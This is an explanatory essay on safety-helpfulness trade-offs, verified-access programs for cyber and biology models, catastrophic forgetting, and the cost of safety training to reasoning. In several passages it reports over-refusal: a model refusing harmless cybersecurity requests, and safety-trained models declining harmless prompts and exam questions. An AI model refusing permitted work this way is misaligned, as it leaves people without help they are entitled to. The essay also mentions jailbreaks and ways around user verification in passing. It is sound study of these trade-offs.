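The evidence that the limited choice of responses caused the trade-off is the strongest, because OpenAI's experiment changed little else and improved both safety and helpfulness. The old labels clearly taught assistants to be evasive, but nobody has measured how much this reduced helpfulness, since *Constitutional AI* changed the labels, the amount of data and the starting model together. The two causes also overlap, because an assistant could always have explained its objections to a harmful request, but training did little to encourage this while a bare refusal scored just as well.

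Neither cause fully explains why Sonnet 5 refuses more cybersecurity requests, both malicious and harmless. Anthropic may have set a stricter threshold, or the model may still confuse malicious and harmless requests that a better model would tell apart. Some of the conflict may come from requests whose wording doesn't reveal their purpose, and better labels would not resolve that.

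## Finding what conflict remains when intentions are hidden

A vaccine researcher may ask an assistant which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, and someone who wants to alter the virus to evade those antibodies may ask the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this example to show that the harm in a request can depend entirely on who sends it and why.

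An assistant's reply depends only on the text it receives and some chance, so two people who send the same text have the same odds of getting each possible reply. Training can change those odds, but it can't make them differ between the two people. Asking people for a reason helps only a little, because someone with bad intentions can copy whatever an honest person would write.

### A thousand identical requests

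Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them would misuse the answer. If the assistant answers a random share a of the requests and refuses the rest, then on average

people helped = 980a

misuses enabled = 20a.

The assistant helps 49 people for each misuse, whatever the value of a. On a graph, the possible results form a straight line from refusing everyone (nobody helped, no misuses) to answering everyone (980 helped, 20 misuses). An assistant that receives only these words, and can only answer in full or refuse, can't do better than this line. The trade-off is fundamental under those conditions, and it comes from the data, as it did for the nurse who had only a thermometer.

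Choosing a point on the line is a value judgment. The developer should answer everyone if one misuse does less harm than 49 useful answers do good, and no one if it does more.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is meant to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. When the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or careful, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix. But Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. By the arithmetic above, declining is right only if the harm from one such misuse outweighs the benefit of 999,999 useful answers, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill millions.

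### Giving everyone part of the answer

An assistant can also leave out the dangerous details, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages. Suppose a partial answer has 70 percent of the benefit and 10 percent of the harm of a full answer. Giving it to all 1,000 people does as much good as fully helping 686 of them and as much harm as 2 misuses. Fully answering a random tenth of the requests would also enable 2 misuses but help only 98 people.

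A partial answer beats the straight line whenever it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. One that kept 30 percent of the benefit and 40 percent of the harm would be worse than answering at random. It would do as much good as 294 full answers and as much harm as 8 misuses, whereas fully answering a random 40 percent of requests would help 392 people with the same amount of harm.

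Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well 20 language models manage such answers. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each containing an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Another model graded the replies to the ambiguous versions:

| Kind of reply to an ambiguous request | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52% |
| General answer on the same topic | 58% |
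| Concrete answer to a safer, related task | 19% |

Leaving out step-by-step instructions was evidently not enough, since a general answer may still reveal how something works or where it is weak. But the models chose how to reply, so they may have reserved general answers for the riskiest requests. The grader's harm ratings for ambiguous requests also differed from people's ratings more than people's ratings differed from one another.

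The same study shows that today's models fail more often than they must when intentions are hidden. Uppaal and colleagues reworded each ambiguous request four times without changing its meaning. In a quarter of the sets of rewordings, a model's replies were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others. When they showed GPT-5.4 the requests it had answered unsafely and asked how to handle them, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. Better training could remove failures like these, because they don't come from missing information about the sender.

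Some requests have no good partial answer. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a software flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender who needs a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real gets little from general advice. To help that defender without helping attackers, a company needs to know more about who is asking.

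### Checking who is asking

Now suppose the company can verify 600 of the 1,000 senders, and only one of the 600 would misuse the answer. Answering just those 600 helps 599 people and allows one misuse. The blind rule, which answers at random, helps 49 people if it allows one misuse.

| Rule | People helped | Misuses | People helped by random full answers at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers to the verified only | 599 | 1 | 49 |
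| Partial answers to everyone | 686 | 2 | 98 |
| Full answers to the verified, partial answers to the rest | 866 | 2.9 | 142 |
| Full answers to everyone | 980 | 20 | 980 |

(For partial answers, the figures are the equivalent numbers of full answers.)

The argument about identical words still holds when the company has only the words to go on. Verification changes that condition by giving the company information that the words don't contain.

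Verification also raises the share of misusers among the people who remain unverified. Of the 400 unverified senders, 381 are honest and 19 would misuse the answer, which is about 20 honest people for each misuser. Suppose the company thinks one misuse is as bad as losing 30 useful answers. Before verification, it would have answered everyone, because there were 49 honest people for each misuser. Afterward, it would answer only the verified people, and the 381 honest people among the rest would lose an answer they used to get.

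If the company thinks one misuse is as bad as losing 100 useful answers, it would refuse everyone without verification, so verification helps 599 people and leaves the others no worse off. Wybitul similarly argues that offering verification for requests a company would otherwise refuse clearly improves usefulness, while requiring it for requests the company now answers has a drawback. Wybitul estimates that this drawback would be small for questions about pathogens, because requiring verification for all of them would affect only about 0.85 percent of requests to Claude.

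### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that the company knows how many people would misuse the answer and how much harm they would do, but in practice nobody knows either number. The example also counts every misuse as equally bad, but a verified professional with bad intentions may be more skilled than other misusers. If that one person would do more than about 30 times as much harm as each of the others, answering the unverified group would cause less harm per person helped.

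Harm may also come from several requests combined. Someone can split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, such as the one about surface proteins. A company that judges each question separately will then underestimate the harm of answering.

The second assumption is that people can't get the answer elsewhere. If 15 of the 20 misusers could find it in a library, answering everyone would add only 5 misuses. Honest people could use the library too, so a refusal would also hurt them less. The case for refusing therefore depends on which group is better at finding another source, and determined misusers may well search harder. For a restricted model, the other source is a rival model with similar abilities. O'Shei therefore argues that restricting access gives defenders a head start but doesn't remove the need to make software more secure.

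Finally, the example assumes that verified people are honest. If 12 of the 600 verified people would misuse the answer, the verified group is no safer than everyone together, and answering its members helps 49 people per misuse, the same as the blind rule. An identity check may deter misuse and help investigators afterward, but it doesn't reveal what the person intends. Misusers can also steal or borrow a verified account. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes penalties for users who let others use their accounts.

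### How companies sort their users

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described schemes that require authorization for dangerous capabilities as hypothetical. By April 2026, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI was opening its cybersecurity tools to a wider group of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

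Anthropic's release of November 9, 2026, closely follows the example's logic. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Unverified users therefore get, in effect, a partial answer, which works well if it keeps most of the benefit and little of the danger.

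Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them also shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards stepped in. The reduction is probably much larger in cybersecurity, but Anthropic lists a score only for Mythos in that area.

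Verified users don't all get the same access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users per organization | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
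| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for the lowest tier needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for the middle tier needs further proof, such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together. Anthropic prohibits some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, in every tier.

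In this example, more dangerous work justifies stricter checks. If one misuse is as bad as losing 500 useful answers, the company can answer the 600 verified people, because 599 of them are honest. If one misuse is as bad as losing 5,000, answering them does more harm than good, and the company needs a check that lets through fewer than one misuser in 5,000 people.

OpenAI also ties access to verification. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, on November 5, 2026, at first to a small number of approved customers. For its access program, Daybreak, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor concerns how much good access would do, which the example ignores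 by counting everyone's benefit equally.

### Unequal access and privacy

O'Shei objects that such programs protect companies that can afford them, but those companies depend on free software maintained by volunteers with no comparable budget. Anthropic's program partly addresses this by letting maintainers and independent researchers apply for the Defense tier on their own. But they need a paid plan, and however honest they are, they can't get the access that allows exploit writing. OpenAI's preference for applicants who can strengthen the whole field may also favor large firms.

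Nationality can also affect who gets access. Wybitul warns that relying on certificates that don't exist in every country would shut out legitimate researchers, and suggests approving them manually in the meantime. When the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, an earlier version, Anthropic first restored access for a set of US organizations.

How serious the inequality is depends partly on what the company would do without verification. If it would refuse everyone, an excluded researcher loses nothing directly. But in cybersecurity, that researcher may still be worse off, because other people's automated tools can find flaws in the researcher's software faster than one person can fix them.

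The privacy objection to verification is that it links people's names to sensitive questions. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to possible government access. The match is weak evidence that officials read anyone's requests, but stored records can leak, and courts can demand them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations, but not individuals, keep the records on their own systems, where automated monitoring would still check them.

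*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's blog post, compares the program to the checks banks run on their customers. A bank looks for activity that differs from a customer's normal pattern. Honest people who test defenses by attacking them stand out all the time, so they are monitored and mistakenly blocked more often than most users.

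Some honest people will refuse to hand over an ID or let a company store their questions. If 100 of the 599 refused, answering only verified people would help 499, still ten times as many as the blind rule helps for one misuse. The other 100 would join the unverified group, where the company can't tell them from the 19 misusers.

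## Looking for one model that keeps both skills: forgetting

Developers usually train a language model in stages, first on general text and later on conversations, refusals or a specialty such as mathematics. Each stage can damage what the model learned before, and researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference" in networks that learn tasks one after another. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that it happens because training on a new task changes parameters (weights) that the old task depends on.

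The resulting trade-off is fundamental only if no model of the same size could have both skills.

### Two weights and two tasks

Forgetting can happen even when a single model could do both tasks perfectly. For example, a model might have two weights, u and v, and output u times its first input plus v times its second. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 2, so u + v must equal 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is also 2, so u must equal 2. The model solves both tasks when u is 2 and v is 0.

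Suppose the weights u and v both start at 0. Training on task A raises them equally and stops when each is 1. Training on task B alone then changes only u, because v is multiplied by 0, and stops when u is 2 and v is still 1. The model now gets B right but gets A wrong, answering 3. B's data could not have shown that v needed to fall.

Alternating between the tasks solves the problem. Another round on A lowers both weights by 0.5, and another round on B brings u back to 2 while v stays at 0.5. The answer to A is now 2.5, and each further pair of rounds halves the remaining error.

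### Joint training as a test

Joint training means training one model on the old and new tasks together. If the jointly trained model does both tasks as well as two separate models of the same size, this proves that one model can hold both skills. Any loss under sequential training must then come from the order or method of training.

A failure of joint training is less conclusive, because the model may be too small, the training may have been too short, or the tasks may contradict each other. Repeating the test with larger models helps separate these causes, since added capacity can help a model that was too small but can't resolve a contradiction between tasks.

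Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of the order of training data on forgetting. They collected successful answers that small language models had produced during reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They trained fresh copies of each starting model on these answers, either in the original order or shuffled. To measure forgetting, they compared the final success rate on each question with the best rate at any point in training.

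The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest difference was for a Llama model learning to program, which lost 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when the answers were shuffled. The data and settings were the same, so the order must have caused the difference. But models trained in the original order reached higher peak accuracy, and in two of the six cases they also finished with higher accuracy.

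### Four remedies and what they need

Replay mixes examples from old tasks into the new training data, which makes the process more like joint training. It requires the old data or a good substitute. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes replay in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. In its simplified setting, if a tenth of the training examples come from old tasks, the best-fitting model assigns a tenth of its probability to the old behavior.

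Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed protecting important weights instead, a method they called elastic weight consolidation. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the quantity that training on task B then minimizes:

total loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on A. Fᵢ measures how strongly the model's answers on A depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ, the overall strength of the protection. Once θᵢ* and Fᵢ are known for every weight, the method needs no examples from A.

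Developers can also average the weights from before and after the new training, which requires only saved copies of both models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies a fourth remedy to safety training. The method uses a small sample of general tasks to find the directions in which changing the weights would affect general ability, then removes those directions from each update.

The two-weight model shows how much the results of these remedies can differ. For protection, the table assumes λ = 1 and defines the loss on B as half the squared error.

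| Training after task A | Final u and v | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B with replay of A | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B with protected weights | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B alone, then averaging | 1.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B with directions that affect A removed | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

Protection fails here because it restricts each weight separately, while task A depends only on their sum. Raising λ moves u from 2 toward 1, and every improvement on A makes B worse by the same amount. A researcher who tried many values of λ would see a perfect trade-off, even though u = 2 and v = 0 would solve both tasks. Removing directions works because it allows only changes that keep the sum constant, so u rises as v falls.

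Real networks have many more weights, and protection often works better in them. In a replication with the same title as the original paper, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that protection greatly reduced forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

### Replay and averaging in language models

OpenAI used replay in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. Training on human feedback had made the model worse at some general language tasks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed its original training data into the reinforcement learning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* notes that replay can reduce such losses but takes more computation and requires developers to choose how much old data to include.

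*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reported promising results from averaging a model's weights from before and after training on human feedback. Its analysis suggests that averaging works better when the old and new tasks are similar, because the two models then represent their inputs in compatible ways and the average can draw on both. These early results suggest that part of the alignment tax was incidental, since changing the method reduced it. Removing interfering directions later improved results further, raising the average gain across safety and general tests from 34 to 43 percent on one seven-billion-parameter model.

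Many developers who adapt a language model don't have its original training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the model can generate a substitute. They trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, which means continuing to train on examples of those tasks. The forgetting disappeared when they saved a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate examples of the old tasks for replay.

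The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues gave it only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text resembling its original training data. They then taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing changes in its predictions on the generated text. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on substitute text from another model's dataset made forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text too.

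### Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation

In 2025, two groups found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a language model mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the observed frontiers of the two methods. At similar performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused large losses, especially in mathematics.

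In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. The table gives results for the larger two, in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: average loss on others | Reinforcement: gain on new task | Reinforcement: average loss on others |
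|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The instruction-following rows are a weaker comparison because supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains there than reinforcement learning did. In the other rows, reinforcement learning gained more or nearly as much, and lost almost nothing.

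Both groups traced the advantage to where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just produced, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers usually come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also tried a more efficient compromise. The model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then imitated the correct ones. This caused little or no forgetting, but generating answers only once, before training began, was not enough to prevent it.

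Training a model to imitate example answers can make it worse at earlier tasks, even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that learning the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on those earlier tasks.

### Why distance from the original model predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argued that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers from those of the original. They measured this distance with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer y. One version is

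KL = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y)/old(y)).

It is zero if the models agree, and it grows when the new model favors answers that the old one rarely gave.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y. The original model gives X 50 percent of the time, Y 10 percent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding the model's own correct answers raises X and Y in proportion, to 83 and 17 percent, which is a divergence of about 0.5 from the original model. If a teacher's examples always use Y, imitation pushes Y toward 100 percent and the divergence toward 2.3. Both methods make the model answer correctly, but imitation changes it much more. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning leads to the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

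They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while no measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58 percent. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71 percent. (These figures use a version of KL that weights answers by the old model's probabilities. In the digit experiment the version above did nearly as well, at 93 percent.)

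The most convincing check used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original network's answers. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the extra forgetting from ordinary imitation was incidental in this experiment.

*TMS* (2026) gives a partial mathematical explanation. It proves that if scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on a set of old questions can change by at most the average of √(2 × KL divergence) on those questions. If the divergence on every old question is 0.005, the average score can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 0.5, the bound allows a fall of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

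But Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on questions from the new task, and this proof doesn't cover those questions. A model's answers could change a great deal on them and hardly at all on questions from old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explained why larger changes on a new task should disrupt earlier abilities.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is also weaker in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. When they taught a small Llama model general knowledge, imitating another model's answers moved it further from the original than imitating its own earlier answers did, but caused less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive relationship on one dataset and an often negative one on another, though with only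 six results for each combination of model and task. Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting but doesn't measure it reliably.

### When reinforcement learning also forgets

Reinforcement learning can cause serious forgetting on a longer series of unfamiliar tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, objected that earlier studies had used old datasets, which the models might have seen before, or a narrow range of tasks. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent datasets in turn, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. These are average accuracies for a model with four billion parameters:

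| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO (reinforcement learning with protected weights) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than imitation, so the results limit the 2025 finding but don't reverse it. Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and needs no data from those tasks. It kept nearly all of the earlier accuracy and learned new tasks almost as well as GSPO, so most of the forgetting under GSPO was incidental. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

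Chen and colleagues had already seen a hint of this problem in a simulation, where reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the new behavior moved further from anything the model did at the start. A model can forget even when it trains on a single fixed dataset. Shen and colleagues point out that in common forms of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The questions it learns from therefore keep changing, and a skill may fade while training concentrates on others. Replaying earlier successes reduced this forgetting.

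### Skills that survive but don't show

A low score on an old task doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it about 20,000 new people, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

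To find out whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, and it still reached 96 percent when they repeated the test at the end of training on the new people. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to use them in its answers. They call this spurious forgetting. They observed something similar in a safety-trained model, which lost its safe behavior after brief training on other examples and regained almost all of it after equally brief retraining.

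Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Freezing the model's lower layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 to 44 percent. This was better than the other methods tested without old data, but far below what retraining recovered.

If old facts remain in the weights after a model learns new ones, a lack of room probably did not cause the drop in recall. Confirming this would also require checking that the recovered model kept the new facts, but the recovery scores cover only the old ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They removed a single direction from each weight update in a language model, which improved its recall of old facts at the same accuracy on new ones.

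Their experiments also explain why forgotten facts sometimes return without retraining. In one, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. Early training had shifted the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, which favored the new answers and hid the old ones. This common shift shrank once the model had learned the new facts individually, but smaller changes to the representation of each old fact kept accumulating and caused lasting loss. A single test during training can't distinguish the temporary loss from the permanent one.

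### Too little room and contradictory tasks

Some forgetting cannot be fixed at a given model size. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with six million parameters could store at most about 3 megabytes. When they trained such a small model on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving, it could not do well in both languages, whatever the mixture.

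They then taught Spanish to two small models while penalizing changes in their predictions on self-generated text. One had originally trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. This trade-off is fundamental for a model of that size, and a larger model would avoid it. The limit may matter in practice, because some developers want models that are cheap to run and so train small ones on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

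Making a model larger doesn't help when tasks contradict each other. If task B had required an answer of 3 for the inputs 1 and 1, no weights could have satisfied both tasks. The same can happen when one group of people prefers a refusal and another prefers an answer to the same request. Adding an input that identifies the task or group removes the contradiction, and instructions to a language model often already do this.

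### What never forgetting would require

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what an algorithm would need to avoid forgetting on every possible series of tasks. In their setup, each task has a set of acceptable weights, and after each new task the algorithm's weights must lie in the overlap of all the sets so far. The algorithm sees each task only once, but it can carry forward any information.

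After task A in the two-weight example, any pair that adds up to 2 is acceptable. An algorithm that remembers only the pair 1 and 1 has no record that 2 and 0 would also work. The next task might require u to be 2, 5 or any other number, and each requirement leaves just one acceptable pair. To be certain of finding it, the algorithm has to remember all the pairs. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory and proved that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal algorithm must have it. The algorithm may treat two solutions as interchangeable only if no possible task would accept one and rule out the other.

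They also argued that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for solving every case would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. The hard part is finding a point where complicated sets overlap, but joint training has to do that too, so this result doesn't show that learning tasks in sequence is harder than learning them together. Their simplest example, a linear model whose errors must all stay below a limit, is also unconvincing, because if the learner keeps the old examples, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

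The memory result is more useful, though it assumes a stricter standard than most developers need to meet. It applies to algorithms that must succeed on every possible series of tasks, but a company's model only has to succeed on the tasks it is trained on. Real tasks also tend to be related, so many of the old solutions that an optimal algorithm must remember will never be needed. If a company has kept its old data, it can replay that data during training, which comes close to the memory that the theorem requires.

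The theorem explains why protecting weights can fail when a developer doesn't have the old data, as happened with u and v. A list of important weights doesn't describe all the other combinations of weights that would have worked. Knoblauch and colleagues cite comparisons in which replay was more reliable for this reason. CPO's results show that protection can still work well on a particular series of five tasks, but don't guarantee that it will work on a sixth.

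## Judging an open case: does safety training cost reasoning ability?

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers often train a model to reason before they train it to refuse harmful requests, and any skill learned in an earlier stage can fade when the training data changes. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model loses during the safety stage and concluded that some loss seems unavoidable when training follows this order.

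### The measured loss

The main experiment used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on an ordinary chat model, Qwen. Huang and colleagues trained each copy of it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, drawn from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, another reasoning model wrote long thoughts that vary with the request.

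| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

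DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than Qwen was before it was trained to reason. That drop is far too large to be chance. The SafeChain loss is less certain, because AIME has only 30 problems and the fall from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of three problems.

In two other reasoning models built on Qwen, a bigger loss in reasoning didn't come with a bigger gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8 points, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The same training lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, and Huang and colleagues suspected that examples do less damage to reasoning when they resemble a model's own writing.

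Reasoning training can also make models less safe. It raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent in s1.1-32B. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) found in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* that it also made models from several families less helpful. We would expect forgetting to cause losses in both directions.

### Is the baseline fair?

Huang and colleagues compared each model with itself before safety training, which is the right starting point. But five passes through the DirectRefusal data also taught the model to stop thinking after one sentence. The study had no control model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts, which would have shown how much of the loss in reasoning ability came from the shorter thinking.

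Some of the lost points may also come from refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model, s1.1-7B, declined about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest after training on DirectRefusal. A model that declines an exam question gets no credit for it, even if it could have worked out the answer.

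*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in ordinary chat models. After training on refusals alone, a Llama model scored 9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 54 percent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mou and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions.

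But short refusals don't fully explain the loss. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a dataset whose thoughts work through the request and its possible harm in three steps. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8 to 21.1 percent, almost as far as after training on DirectRefusal, when it fell to 18.5 percent. They also cite *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, as finding that shorter thoughts in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

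### Can one model be safe and reason well?

The cleanest test so far uses Huang and colleagues' short refusals and changes only the training method. Ordinary training can change every number in a weight matrix independently. Low-rank training, also called LoRA, freezes the matrix and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the smallest such update has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. It can teach the model a simple new behavior but has little capacity to change anything else.

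Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. Low-rank training made them about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion model lost a little on two programming tests and the 8-billion model a little on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. So training on one-line refusals doesn't have to ruin a model's reasoning. But the safety tests left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so we don't know whether low-rank training protects as well against those.

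Xie and colleagues changed the data instead. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words, then trained it on the result. These are its scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests:

| Safety training | Average reasoning accuracy | Average share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full, original DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Full, rewritten DirectRefusal | 48.7% | 96.3% |
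| Low-rank, original DirectRefusal | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Low-rank, rewritten DirectRefusal | 59.2% | 98.7% |

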